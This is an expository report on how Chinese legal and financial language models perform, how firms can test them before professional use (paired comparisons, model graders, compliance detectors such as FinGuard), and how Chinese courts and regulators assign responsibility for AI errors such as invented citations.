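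The draft still mattered for the search. On the legal questions, the top result found with the draft was the right article about as often as the right article appeared anywhere in the top five found with the question. The draft helped only slightly in finding similar cases. When the team searched with GPT-4's own drafts, the final answers on three of the four tasks were worse than the small model's unrevised answers.

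The first three columns measure whether the answer names the right provision or charge, not whether the advice is sound. The scores for articles and charges may also be inflated, because those test cases come from a public collection of criminal judgments that also appeared in the official database, and the team trained its model on judgments from that database. The main comparison does not include GPT-4 revising a draft without retrieved text, so it cannot show how much retrieval contributed.

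These results are from 2023, and general models have since learned far more Chinese law, so a small legal model's draft may add less today. A law firm that copied the original design would also send its clients' questions to OpenAI.

### Why the article's text did not fix prison terms

LawBench (Fei et al.) tested whether models could use a statute once they had it. In two tasks, the model predicts the prison term from the facts, the charge and the number of the article that applies. In the second task, it also receives the article's text. The table shows the scores of the two leading models from each category.

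| Model | Article number only | With article text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| ChatGPT | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| InternLM-Chat-7B-8K | 63.2 | 67.2 |
| Fuzi.mingcha (legal) | 77.2 | 75.5 |
| ChatLaw-13B (legal) | 76.2 | 73.6 |

Adding the article's text lowered four of the six scores, including those of both legal models. Fei and colleagues conclude that most models cannot use the article effectively, but there are other possible explanations. An article usually sets only a sentencing range. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) gives the example of less serious intentional homicide, for which Article 232 of the Criminal Law allows three to ten years. If a model can already recall that range, the text adds no information.

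The test settings may also have affected the results. Fei and colleagues put the article at the end of the question and cut off the end of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens, so in a long case they could have removed the text whose effect they wanted to measure.

Newer models, at least small ones, still show the problem. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) gives LawBench scores for six configurations of Qwen3 at each of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Giving the model the text of the law article lowered the score in 11 of the 18 comparisons, once from 71.8 to 42.8, and raised it in the other seven.

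For large models, the evidence is less direct. In one test in *VERDICT* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 could search a library of statutes. It got 83% of articles and 81% of charges right but only 35% of prison terms, even though the test sorts terms into ten ranges. There is no score without the search, so the result doesn't show whether retrieval helped, only that prison terms remain hard with it. *RLJP* (2025) also reports lower accuracy for prison terms than for articles or charges.

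A system probably needs sources that narrow the range of sentences the law allows. For a theft just over the criminal threshold, the Criminal Law allows up to three years in prison, while the Supreme People's Court's sentencing guidelines set the starting point at one year or less. The *LegalEvolver* system can search such guidelines, as well as precedents that list the prison term and sentencing factors.

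### Errors that survive the search

Retrieval can supply the wrong version of a law. Xu and colleagues asked Doubao, with search switched on, for Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as of 27 June 2017. It identified the version in force but gave Article 11 of the 1989 law, whose subject had since moved to Article 12. The legislature also passed a further revision on 27 June 2017 that took effect only on 1 July, so a statute database needs to record, for every version, the date it was passed and the date it took effect.

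Cases cause a different problem, because a real case that does not support the claim is harder to spot than an invented one. False citations have already turned up in a Chinese court, but a reader can catch an invented case by looking up its number. One dispute in Xu and colleagues' test concerns a cargo of palm oil that the ship's crew partly sold and partly smuggled into China. The buyer had insured it against "all risks" and won at first instance. Hainan's high court rejected the claim in 1997, and the Supreme People's Court overturned that decision in 2004. A search for similar facts could return the 1997 judgment, and a model could cite it accurately as authority for a reading that the highest court had rejected.

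Even official guidance can lapse. The Supreme People's Court publishes guiding cases as references for other courts, and Xu and colleagues excluded two of the 256 published by April 2025 because they were no longer in effect.

A model can also misread the right source. When Huang and colleagues gave Chinese-LLaMA an article that restricts when a husband may sue for divorce, it answered that the wife could not sue. Lawyer LLaMA, which had legal training, got this right. But even the stepdaughter answer that Huang and colleagues present as a good one omits the condition in Article 1072 of the Civil Code that a step-parent has a parent's duties only towards a stepchild he or she has actually raised. Checking the article numbers would not reveal this omission, because the citation is correct.

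### Training, retrieval or both

Retrieval takes much less computing to set up and update than continued pretraining, which alone took Wan and colleagues 167 hours on 32 A100 processors, or about 5,300 processor hours. A search system has to turn each article into a vector only once, and when a law changes, the operator can add the new text the same day. The operator must keep the old text too, because courts often apply the law that was in force when the events took place. Retrieval does require more computing for every question, since the model has to process the retrieved text each time.

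Retrieval also makes answers easier to trace, because a reviewer can open the retrieved article but can't find in a model's weights the judgment that taught it a rule. This works only if the library is sound. Wu and colleagues included bar exam questions and answers from 2016 to 2020 in LuWen's library, most of which predate the Civil Code.

Training is still useful when a model can look up the law. Fei and colleagues argue that no search reliably finds every provision relevant to a complicated case, and that a model must know basic legal concepts to connect the provisions it retrieves. Training could also teach a model to ignore irrelevant articles, as it did for Lawyer LLaMA.

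Recent tests of the combination are less informative than they look. In results that Wu and colleagues published in 2026, human evaluators gave LuWen 84.0 out of 100 on 50 questions about statutes, compared with 44.0 for a version of Baichuan with legal instruction tuning and 38.0 for GPT-3.5. LuWen used both continued pretraining and retrieval, so either could explain its 40-point lead over the Baichuan version. The test also used a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023.

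None of these tests covers Chinese financial data. A developer who wants to know whether a model such as XuanYuan answers better from a company report with a known date than from memory would have to run that comparison.

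## How to test such a system before professional use

Published tests leave gaps, so a law firm or bank has to test a system on its own work before relying on it. The test should cover the complete system staff will use, including the prompt, the search function and the library of statutes or reports, because changing any of these can change the answers.

### Deciding which errors matter

The tester first writes down what the system will do, who will read its answers and what harm each kind of mistake could do. For example, a dismissed worker on the mainland generally has one year to apply for labour arbitration, whereas the general time limit for civil claims is three years. If a system that answers employment questions tells her she has three years, she may lose her claim. If it gives the right deadline but the wrong article number, a lawyer can quickly correct it. A simple error count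 gives these mistakes equal weight, so the tester should set a separate limit for serious errors before seeing any results.

For *Categorized Regulation of Large-scale Model Hallucinations In Legal Scenarios*, Feng and Shen (2026) interviewed people about the use of language models by Chinese public authorities. They found three main kinds of error: false statements of law, false facts, and rules wrongly applied to the facts. They also tested models on drunk-driving cases as police, prosecutors and courts handle them, and the errors clustered at one or two decision points. A tester should therefore split a task into its separate decisions and report an error rate for each, because a system can have a good average and still often get one decision wrong. Feng and Shen grade the risk of each use by how directly it affects someone's rights and how much discretion the official has.

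### Comparing systems on the same questions

The specialised model, its exact base model and a current general model should all answer the same questions, with the same search results where the system uses retrieval. Suppose a firm puts 500 questions to a specialised model and its base, with these invented results:

| | Specialised model right | Specialised model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 310 | 40 |
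| Base model wrong | 60 | 90 |

Suppose a firm tests both models on 500 questions, and the base model gets 350 right (70%) and the specialised model 370 (74%). If the training fixed 60 errors and introduced 40 new ones, the four-point gain shows only the net effect. Someone has to read those 40 answers, because if several give wrong deadlines that the base model had right, the firm may do better with the base model.

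The evidence for the gain is also borderline. The 400 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better. If training had made no real difference, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would then occur 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. A common approximation,

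*z* = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0,

gives 4.6%, just below it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the probability would fall to about 0.6%, which is much stronger evidence of a gain, but the specialised model would still have made 80 new errors.

When graders give points instead of marking answers right or wrong, testers can use a paired bootstrap to compare two models. A program draws questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, calculates the gap between the models' scores on those questions, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval. Chen and colleagues did this with 20,000 draws for LexRubric, their test of open-ended legal questions. The top two models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, differed by 0.09 points, with an interval from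 −1.06 to 1.25. Because the interval includes zero, that difference is not a good reason for a firm to choose one over the other.

### Finding questions the models have not seen

The questions should be based on events and documents from after all the compared systems were trained. Otherwise, a model may have seen the answers. If a system uses retrieval, the tester must also remove from its library the judgment or report that a question came from if it contains the finished answer. The statutes and company filings that staff would normally consult should stay.

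A firm's closed files are a good source of test material once the firm has removed clients' details. They include matters that never reached a published judgment. Hu and colleagues say their court-judgment test, ChJGBench, may not fully represent such matters. The files also show how clients phrase their questions.

A purely random sample may contain too few unusual cases. Hu and colleagues dealt with this by changing the share of each case type, *P*, to

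share in the test = 0.3*P* + 0.7 × √*P* / Σ√*P*

If 90% of a firm's questions concern loans and 10% concern shipping, but the test raises shipping to about 20%, the firm should weight each topic's results by its original share to estimate how often the system will be wrong in daily use.

Good test questions are expensive. For LexRubric, Chen and colleagues paid each legal expert between $44 and $74 per question to write a reference answer and marking criteria. The total was about $154,000 for 872 questions, with three experts per question. At the same rates, 300 questions with one expert each would cost roughly $13,000 to $22,000.

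### Why exam scores and word overlap mislead

Public exam questions are free but a poor substitute for real client questions. An exam question normally supplies the facts needed to answer it, whereas clients leave facts out and add irrelevant ones. In LexRubric, Kimi K2.6 scored 81.6% on exam-style questions but 72.8% on requests for advice, and most other strong models also did better on the exam questions. *PLAWBENCH* (2026) reports that none of ten leading models did well on 850 questions from 13 areas of Chinese legal practice.

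Some exam questions have little to do with advising a client. One question in LawBench asks which option does not belong to the "socialist rule of law", and the expected answer is "openness and fairness" (Sprick, *AI for China's Courts*, 2026). Financial exams also don't measure errors that build up over several steps. Ding and colleagues found that models scored 15.4 points lower on complete chains of financial tasks than on the separate steps.

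Measures of word overlap, like those LawBench uses for advice, can favour a wrong answer over a right one. ROUGE-L, one such measure, finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of each text and combines the two results in the same way as F1. The dismissed worker who earned 10,000 yuan a month for four years can claim 80,000 yuan, so the reference answer is 公司应当支付赔偿金八万元 ("The company must pay compensation of 80,000 yuan").

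| Answer | Meaning | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 公司应当支付赔偿金四万元 | The company must pay compensation of 40,000 yuan | 0.92 |
| 劳动者可以要求八万元 | The worker can claim 80,000 yuan | 0.27 |

An answer can differ from the correct one by a single character and still cost a worker half her money, so measures of textual similarity can miss serious errors. Hu and colleagues rejected such measures for ChJGBench because a judgment in the right format could score well even with the wrong charge.

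### Checking every citation and figure

A checker compares every citation with the law in force on the relevant date, compares every figure with the report it came from, and repeats any calculation. Units need special care in Chinese accounts because a system that reads a figure in 万元 (ten thousand yuan) as yuan gives a result 10,000 times too small.

Finding no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. Suppose a firm checks 300 answers and finds no invented citation. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

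*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a firm checks 300 answers and finds no invented citations, the true rate of answers containing them could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers checked, so the firm would need about 3,000 answers without an error to bring it down to 0.1%.

The calculation also requires the 300 answers to be a random sample of the work the system will do. If only 30 of them concern shipping, the limit for shipping is nearly 10%.

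Commercial research tools need the same check. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) assessed leading AI tools for legal research. According to the headline of *AI on Trial*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), legal models hallucinate on at least one in six queries.

### Having qualified people grade the advice

People qualified in the relevant field of mainland law or finance need to judge whether the advice is complete and sensible, because checking citations does not show this. At least two of them should grade each answer independently, without knowing which system wrote it.

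Narrow criteria make grading more consistent. The LexRubric experts wrote criteria that each cover one point and can be answered only yes or no. "Cites the right article and applies it correctly" would have to be split into two criteria, because an answer might do only one of the two.

The test should also include answers written by the firm's own staff, mixed in with the rest. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a 5% error rate is better or worse than current practice. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which four AI products and a group of lawyers answered 200 questions on American legal research. According to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025), the products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. The specialist legal products were only slightly ahead of ChatGPT in most areas.

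### When another model can do the grading

Using a model as grader is much cheaper, but the tester must first compare its decisions with those of experts. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two graders who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For ChJGBench, Hu and colleagues had Qwen3-Plus and three legal professionals each compare points from generated judgments with points from the real ones, and label each pair equivalent, partly equivalent or different. The professionals' majority label served as the standard. Kappa measures agreement between such labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

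| What the grader compared | Items | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in administrative cases | 50 | 0.89 |
| Disputed issues | 50 | 0.82 |
| The court's reasons | 50 | 0.70 |

Qwen3-Plus disagreed with the majority on 17 of the 150 items. Agreement was lowest on reasons, partly because two different legal arguments can both be plausible. With only 50 items per row, a few different decisions would noticeably change these figures.

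The LexRubric grader had a harder task because it marked free-text advice. It agreed with experts on 79% of decisions, but about half would have matched by chance, so its kappa was only 0.59. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) used models to mark answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam and concluded that models could not yet replace independent examiners. Their models date from 2025, but the result is still a reason not to let a model mark a whole legal argument without an expert check.

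A model grader is therefore most useful for narrow comparisons with a reference answer and for ranking many versions of a system, but much less useful for measuring how often rare, serious errors occur. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error, and the grader catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the sound answers. It would flag 67 answers, 49 of them sound, and the apparent error rate would be 6.7% instead of 2%. Experts should read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the others. The grader, or at least a second grader, should also come from a different developer than the models in the test, to reveal any favouritism.

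### Testing when the system should decline

Some test questions should have no direct answer. The tester can remove a necessary fact, ask about a rule missing from the library, or ask for a figure that a company has not yet published. The right response may be to decline, ask for the missing fact or refer the user to a professional. Before writing their criteria, the LexRubric experts agreed on standards for how a system should handle situations such as missing information, legal uncertainty, urgent deadlines and questions whose answer depends on the jurisdiction.

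The tester needs to measure both how often the system answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it could have answered. Both are needed because a system that refused every question would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless. If the system also reports its confidence, the tester can use the same questions to check whether that confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

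### Suitability and disclosure in finance

Financial advice can be accurate and still be wrong for the client. A suitable recommendation depends on the client's age, income, savings, plans and willingness to take risks. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested how far four GPT models used such information. They created 1,000 artificial clients whose characteristics varied almost independently, then trained simple statistical models to predict each recommendation from those characteristics. They measured how far the recommendations depended on a few of them with

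concentration = Σ *s*ⱼ²

where *s*ⱼ is the share of the prediction due to characteristic *j*. If five characteristics count equally, the result is 0.2. If one accounts for 80% and the other four for 5% each, it is 0.65. For GPT-4o's recommendations on shares, it was 0.78. In most of the models, the client's stated willingness to take risks accounted for 57% to 88% of the prediction, while income counted for very little. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Reading single answers would not reveal this problem, because each one can look reasonable.

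That stated willingness is also unreliable. In the American survey used by Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) in *Same Person, Different Advice*, 41% of households gave a different answer to the same risk question two years later. The researchers described 800 of the surveyed households to seven recent models twice, changing only that answer. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

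Bakshi and colleagues also tested remedies. When they told the models that the answer was unreliable, the models recommended 22% stocks instead of 4% to clients unwilling to take any risk, which is arguably worse. One clarifying question worked much better in a scripted test, reducing the difference in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 if the client corrected the answer. A Chinese bank could run both tests with its own client questionnaire and products. Neither study included Chinese clients or a specialised Chinese model.

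To test disclosure, the tester lists what a client must learn about each product, such as the fees, the possible loss and how long the money is tied up. The graders then check that each item appears and matches the prospectus. They should read whole conversations. *Between the Lines* (2026) points out that under American rules, whether a reply counts as investment advice depends on the whole dialogue. "Yes, that fund is fine" may be harmless in a general discussion, but not after the client has mentioned her savings and her plan to retire next year. Some conversations should be hostile, like those in CNFinBench, in which models broke more rules after the first turn.

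### FinGuard and regulatory compliance

The most detailed Chinese work on compliance is *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that checks other models' conversations for breaches of financial rules. The team started from 3,120 public documents issued by Chinese financial regulators. They used a large Qwen model to extract the prohibited behaviour from each document and a program to group the results. Three senior financial experts then revised the groups into 35 kinds of violation, including forged loan documents, hidden investment risks and failure to check a customer's identity.

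The team then generated questions that seek help with each violation, disguised many of them, and wrote a lawful counterpart for each. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" was paired with "How to identify fabricated financial statements". These pairs prevent a detector from succeeding just by looking for suspicious words. Several models answered the questions, including some without their safety training.

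Three financial experts labelled 1,050 question-and-answer pairs for the FinGuard-Bench test set. They agreed on 86.9% at first, revised 108 labels after discussion and discarded 30 pairs they could not agree on. A bank should keep such disputed cases in its own test, since its customers will also ask borderline questions. In 2.9% of the remaining 1,020 pairs, the question was lawful but the answer was not, so a filter that checks only customers' questions would miss these violations.

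Dou and colleagues trained the detector from Qwen3-8B, mostly on automatically labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations. The row for flagging everything is calculated from the share of violations in the test.

| Detector | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (FinGuard's base model) | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
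| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| Flagging everything | 84.4 | 47.2 |
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |

Specialised training clearly helped in this matched comparison. But 73% of the test questions are requests for help with a violation, so a program that flagged every question would score higher than both large general models. The scores for answers are more informative, because only 31% of the answers are violations.

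FinGuard also had an advantage because its training and test data came from the same process. The team collected about 13 answers to each question and split the data by question-and-answer pair, so the same question could appear in both sets with different answers. They describe no step to prevent this.

A second test used internal policies from sources outside the training data. Experts wrote 100 questions that would violate these policies. FinGuard's F1 was 68.4, rising to 93.6 after further training on the policy documents. Because every question was a violation, there could be no false alarms, so these scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 of the 100 before the further training and 88 after it. A bank therefore can't assume that a detector trained on public regulations will enforce the bank's own rules. The test did not measure how many lawful questions the retrained detector would block.

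False alarms could be a serious burden in practice. If FinGuard's precision and recall on answers are both about 85%, it wrongly flags around 6.5% of lawful answers. If 1% of a bank's answers are violations, then in 10,000 answers the detector would catch about 85 of the 100 violations and raise about 645 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in eight would be correct.

Dou and colleagues note that the rules they used will become outdated, and that they did not test FinGuard against general methods of evading safety filters. A bank could use such a detector to choose conversations for review, but should not assume a conversation is compliant just because the detector raised no warning.

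### Piloting with full review

A system that passes these tests can move to a pilot, in which a qualified person checks every answer before anyone relies on it. The firm records each correction, how serious the error was and how long the review took. It can also plant known errors in some drafts to measure how many the reviewers catch, as long as someone removes any they miss before the work leaves the firm.

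When reviewers see a model's draft may affect their judgment. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a Chinese court where judges first decide a case, a model then writes reasons for that decision, and the judges revise them. They argue that this could amplify errors, because a fluent justification strengthens the judge's first view. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. A firm could test whether the order matters by randomly assigning some reviewers to see the draft immediately and others to note their own answer first.

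Large randomised trials are feasible in China. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial at Alibaba in early 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents and about 2.56 million chats. But published validations of legal and financial systems are rare. Sprick writes that it is unclear how the Supreme People's Court tested Faxin, the legal model it introduced in November 2024, and that no LawBench results for the model are available.

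Courts publish figures on speed more often than on accuracy. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the city's system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. Neither figure shows how many drafts contained errors, and the comparison between years has no control group. Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings* reports that Chinese courts claimed "70% accuracy" in 2023, when a court in Suzhou was piloting a drafting system. That figure means little without a definition of an accurate draft and a count of the serious errors in the other 30%.

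Most research with Chinese legal professionals is small-scale or about design. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025), for example, involved legal workers in a case study of searching for precedents. *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) notes that prosecutors remain hesitant to use language models despite heavy investment. There seems to be no published field trial that measures errors when Chinese financial advisers or bank staff use a specialised model.

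### Does full review cancel the saving?

For some tasks, checking everything the system writes takes as long as doing the work without it. Suppose a lawyer needs 60 minutes to write an answer alone, and has to rewrite a quarter of the system's drafts from scratch. If a review takes 20 minutes, the average is 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35 minutes per answer, a saving of 25. If the lawyer has to repeat the research and a review takes 50 minutes, the average is 65 minutes, 5 more than working alone.

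The system saves time only on tasks that are quicker to check than to do. A lawyer can quickly confirm a date in a contract if the system links to the right page, but confirming that no other statute affects a transaction may mean repeating the whole search.

The best field evidence comes from Pakistan, where *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first got an AI assistant and training in using it, the second got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. With the assistant and specific training, courts at the median level of participation resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The specific training also led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarising text, and less for open legal questions, whose answers take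 longer to verify.

These results show that professionals can save time while remaining responsible for their decisions. However, the judges may not have checked every sentence, and appeals are only a rough measure of quality. Pakistan's common-law courts also differ from China's, so a Chinese firm would need to measure the time saved in its own pilot.

If a pilot finds few serious errors in low-risk work, such as internal news summaries, the firm could move from reviewing every answer to checking a random sample. It should keep full review for advice that a client will act on, because one missed deadline can cost more than many hours of checking.

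### Retesting after every change

The results apply only to the version the firm tested. The system needs another test whenever the model, prompt, search function, library or law changes. The same paired method works, with the old version in place of the base model, and someone should again read the answers that were right before and are now wrong. If an outside company runs the model, the contract should require notice of updates, because the company could otherwise replace the model without the firm knowing.

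When a law changes, the tester corrects the answer key and then adds questions about situations before and after the change took effect. For the Company Law's five-year limit on paying in capital, one question could concern a company founded in June 2024 and another a company founded that July. Transitional rules give existing companies until 30 June 2027 to bring longer payment periods within the new limit. A system that has only replaced "no fixed limit" with "five years" could therefore give the wrong deadline for the June company, even though it would get the July company right.

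Developers who see the same questions repeatedly will adjust the system to them, even without meaning to. The firm should therefore keep one fixed set of questions to detect new errors and a second, secret set that it regularly replaces with recent cases.

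## Who must check the output under Chinese rules

In a case reported in July 2026, a judge at Xiling District Court in Yichang, Hubei province, reprimanded a lawyer for submitting false material that an AI tool had helped to produce. The lawyer had filed a set of precedents and rules to support the client's claims in a case about products passed off as medicines. *案号是假的，案例是错的，律师竟用AI案例提交法院，被当庭训诫* (庞 and 李, 2026) describes five faults that the judge found.

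| What the lawyer submitted | What was wrong | How to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A real case with its real web address | The holding was invented | Read the judgment |
| A judgment from another province, with a case number and a link | The official database had no such number | Look up the number |
| A case with a real number | The number belonged to an unrelated judgment on assisting online crime | Open the judgment |
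| A judicial interpretation | The wording had been altered | Compare it with the official text |
| A notice from a government department | The main clauses were invented | Compare it with the notice |

A program that checks only whether each case number exists would catch the second fault and miss the other four. The lawyer explained that an assistant had gathered the material with AI and that nobody had fully checked it. The court held that the lawyer still had a duty to verify everything submitted to it. 庞 and 李 do not name the tool, so the case is not evidence about specialised legal models in particular.

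### Papers filed in court

The Supreme People's Court put the duty to check AI output in writing on 7 September 2026, in *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), its opinions on trying disputes that involve AI. The 24 articles direct judges on how to apply existing statutes, because China has no general law on AI. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the State Council was working on one in May.

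In *最高法答南都* (2026), Si Yanli, deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, explained the rule on filings to a reporter. Anyone taking part in a lawsuit who uses AI to prepare a pleading or a report on similar cases must check that the statutes, interpretations and cases in it are genuine and accurate before filing it. They must also tell the court that they used AI. They are responsible for any errors and cannot use "AI hallucination" as a defence.

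The rule covers the parties as well as their lawyers. A dismissed worker who drafts her own claim with a free legal model therefore has the same duty as a law firm. But she is much less likely to notice that an article on mass layoffs does not apply to her.

Penalties depend on intent. Under Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Law, a court can fine or detain someone who uses AI to forge evidence, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. Si named no fixed penalty for carelessness. The lawyer in Yichang got a reprimand, and in 2025 a court in Tongzhou, Beijing, criticised another lawyer in its judgment for submitting an invented precedent in a dispute over shares held on someone else's behalf.

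The duty applies to the document, not the model. A lawyer may use an untested tool if someone checks everything it contributed to the filing. A firm that has carefully validated its system must still check every citation it files.

### Judges who use AI

When courts use such systems themselves, they follow the opinions on AI in judicial work that the Supreme People's Court issued in December 2022. Under these opinions, AI may assist judges but may never decide a case in their place, however far the technology advances. Judges can choose whether to use AI's help and remain responsible for the decision.

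The 2022 opinions also require those responsible to be able to review and assess how a system handles data and supports legal reasoning, in a way that people can explain, test and verify. When a product goes into use, its functions, performance and limits must be explained in terms that users can understand. These duties apply both before and after a system goes into use, but the opinions set no minimum accuracy. A court could comply without publishing an error rate, which may be one reason so little is known about how the Supreme People's Court tested its own model, Faxin.

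*司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide from Shenzhen's intermediate court and three research institutions, extends the principle to AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps on their own. It describes agents as useful for serving documents, entering data and answering simple queries, but warns that judges could keep their formal powers while the agent makes the decisions in practice. The guide offers general principles and is not binding.

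### When a wrong answer causes a loss

Suppose a public chatbot tells the dismissed worker that she has three years to apply for arbitration, when she has only one, and she loses her claim. Under Article 3 of the 2026 opinions, the provider is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute imposes liability without fault or presumes fault. The judge should consider how the system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, what risks it posed, and what the developer and provider did or could have done to prevent harm. For users, the judge considers how far they could foresee and control the damage.

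A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, but the worker probably couldn't use that rule. Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026) that the court applies product liability to AI in physical products such as self-driving cars, whereas generative AI mainly produces information.

A case at the Hangzhou Internet Court shows how hard it can be to prove fault. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about a college and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he supplied details from the college's website, then suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang.

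The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system has no legal personality and that its "promise" did not bind the company. According to 浙江法治报, the court also found that the company had prominently warned users about the system's limits and used common industry measures to improve accuracy. It concluded that the company was not at fault and that the man's rights had not been harmed. Neither side appealed.

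The worker would have a stronger case on harm because she lost a claim worth money, but she would still have to show that the provider was at fault. That could be difficult if the provider had warned users about errors and connected the model to a current statute database. If competitors routinely used retrieval and the provider did not, she could argue that it had fallen short of industry practice.

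A specialised provider may also have to meet a higher standard. Article 2 directs courts to distinguish between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones, when dividing responsibility, but it doesn't specify which type has the heavier duty. However, Article 3 makes the context and potential risks part of the test for fault, and a company that advertises a model for legal advice can foresee that people will act on its answers.

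### False statements about people

Article 7 has a more specific rule for AI output that harms someone's reputation or privacy. Suppose a financial model falsely states that a named executive was convicted of fraud. The executive can notify the provider, giving initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider then fails to take prompt measures, such as stopping the output, it becomes liable for the damage. Users who deliberately induce a model to produce such statements are liable themselves.

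Zhou Jiahai, the court's research director, explained that the notice requirement exists because providers cannot predict every prompt or review every answer in advance (quoted in 程, 2026, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*). *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court's own newspaper, reports that judges may still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a provider liable even without a notice if it knew or should have known of an obvious infringement. It also mentions a case in which a provider was held responsible after its model invented criminal charges against someone.

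The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop other people's copies from repeating a false statement. The firm running a copy can block the output, so it makes more sense to send the notice to that firm. This fits the court's principle, stated for copyright disputes, that responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care.

Records will matter in any of these disputes. 程 notes that if a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain. A firm should therefore keep its test results, the version of the model it used and a log of the model's answers.

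### What providers must do before launch

The interim measures on generative AI services place some duties on providers that apply before anything goes wrong. The Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August (Chen Xiaoxia, 2023). The consultation draft had required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text requires providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable, which providers of language models can realistically do.

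The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a law firm that runs a model only for its own staff. If the firm puts the same model on its website to answer visitors' questions, it becomes a provider, even if it accesses the model through another company's interface.

Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Under technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, people review such a service's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The questions mainly look for illegal content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The requirements list inaccuracy as a risk for uses with high safety needs, such as medical information and psychological counselling, but a legal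 chatbot could probably pass while citing a repealed statute.

*生成式人工智能虚假信息风险与治理研究* (2024) criticises the interim measures for prohibiting false information without making clear who supervises it or who is liable. The 2026 opinions clarify some of this, but only for disputes that reach a court.

### Banks, insurers and advisers

Mainland financial regulators have dealt with AI partly through rules on particular activities. The table compares three of these rules with a circular from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which supervises brokers, fund managers and investment advisers.

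| Rule | Who is bound | Before use | During and after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset management guidance, 2018 | Firms that use AI to advise investors or manage assets | Hold an advisory licence to give advice; report the model's main parameters and logic if it manages assets | Warn investors of the algorithm's flaws; compensate them for losses caused by mismanagement |
| Online lending measures, 2020 | Commercial banks | Have each risk model independently reviewed | Monitor models and withdraw those that stop working |
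| Data security measures, December 2024 | Banks and insurers | Vet outside models; make models verifiable and traceable | Monitor results, explain how data affects decisions, and keep a fallback plan |
| SFC circular, November 2024 | Firms licensed by the SFC | Validate the model and test it with varied prompts | Have a person check facts before advice reaches a client; disclose the use of AI |

The lending measures contain the clearest mainland requirement for testing models before use, but they apply to models that assess borrowers and manage credit risk. Under these measures, a bank would need an independent review to use XuanYuan for scoring loan applicants, but not for explaining mortgage terms.

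The 2018 guidance fits language models poorly. A simple robo-adviser might have a few dozen settings, such as the share of stocks for each level of risk, and a regulator can learn something from reading them. A regulator could not tell from a list of XuanYuan-70B's 70 billion parameters whether its advice is sound.

The data security measures apply more broadly, but "verifiable" does not set an accuracy standard, so a bank has to decide how many wrong answers it will accept and how to count them. It could use a detector such as FinGuard for part of the monitoring, but would remain responsible for anything the detector missed.

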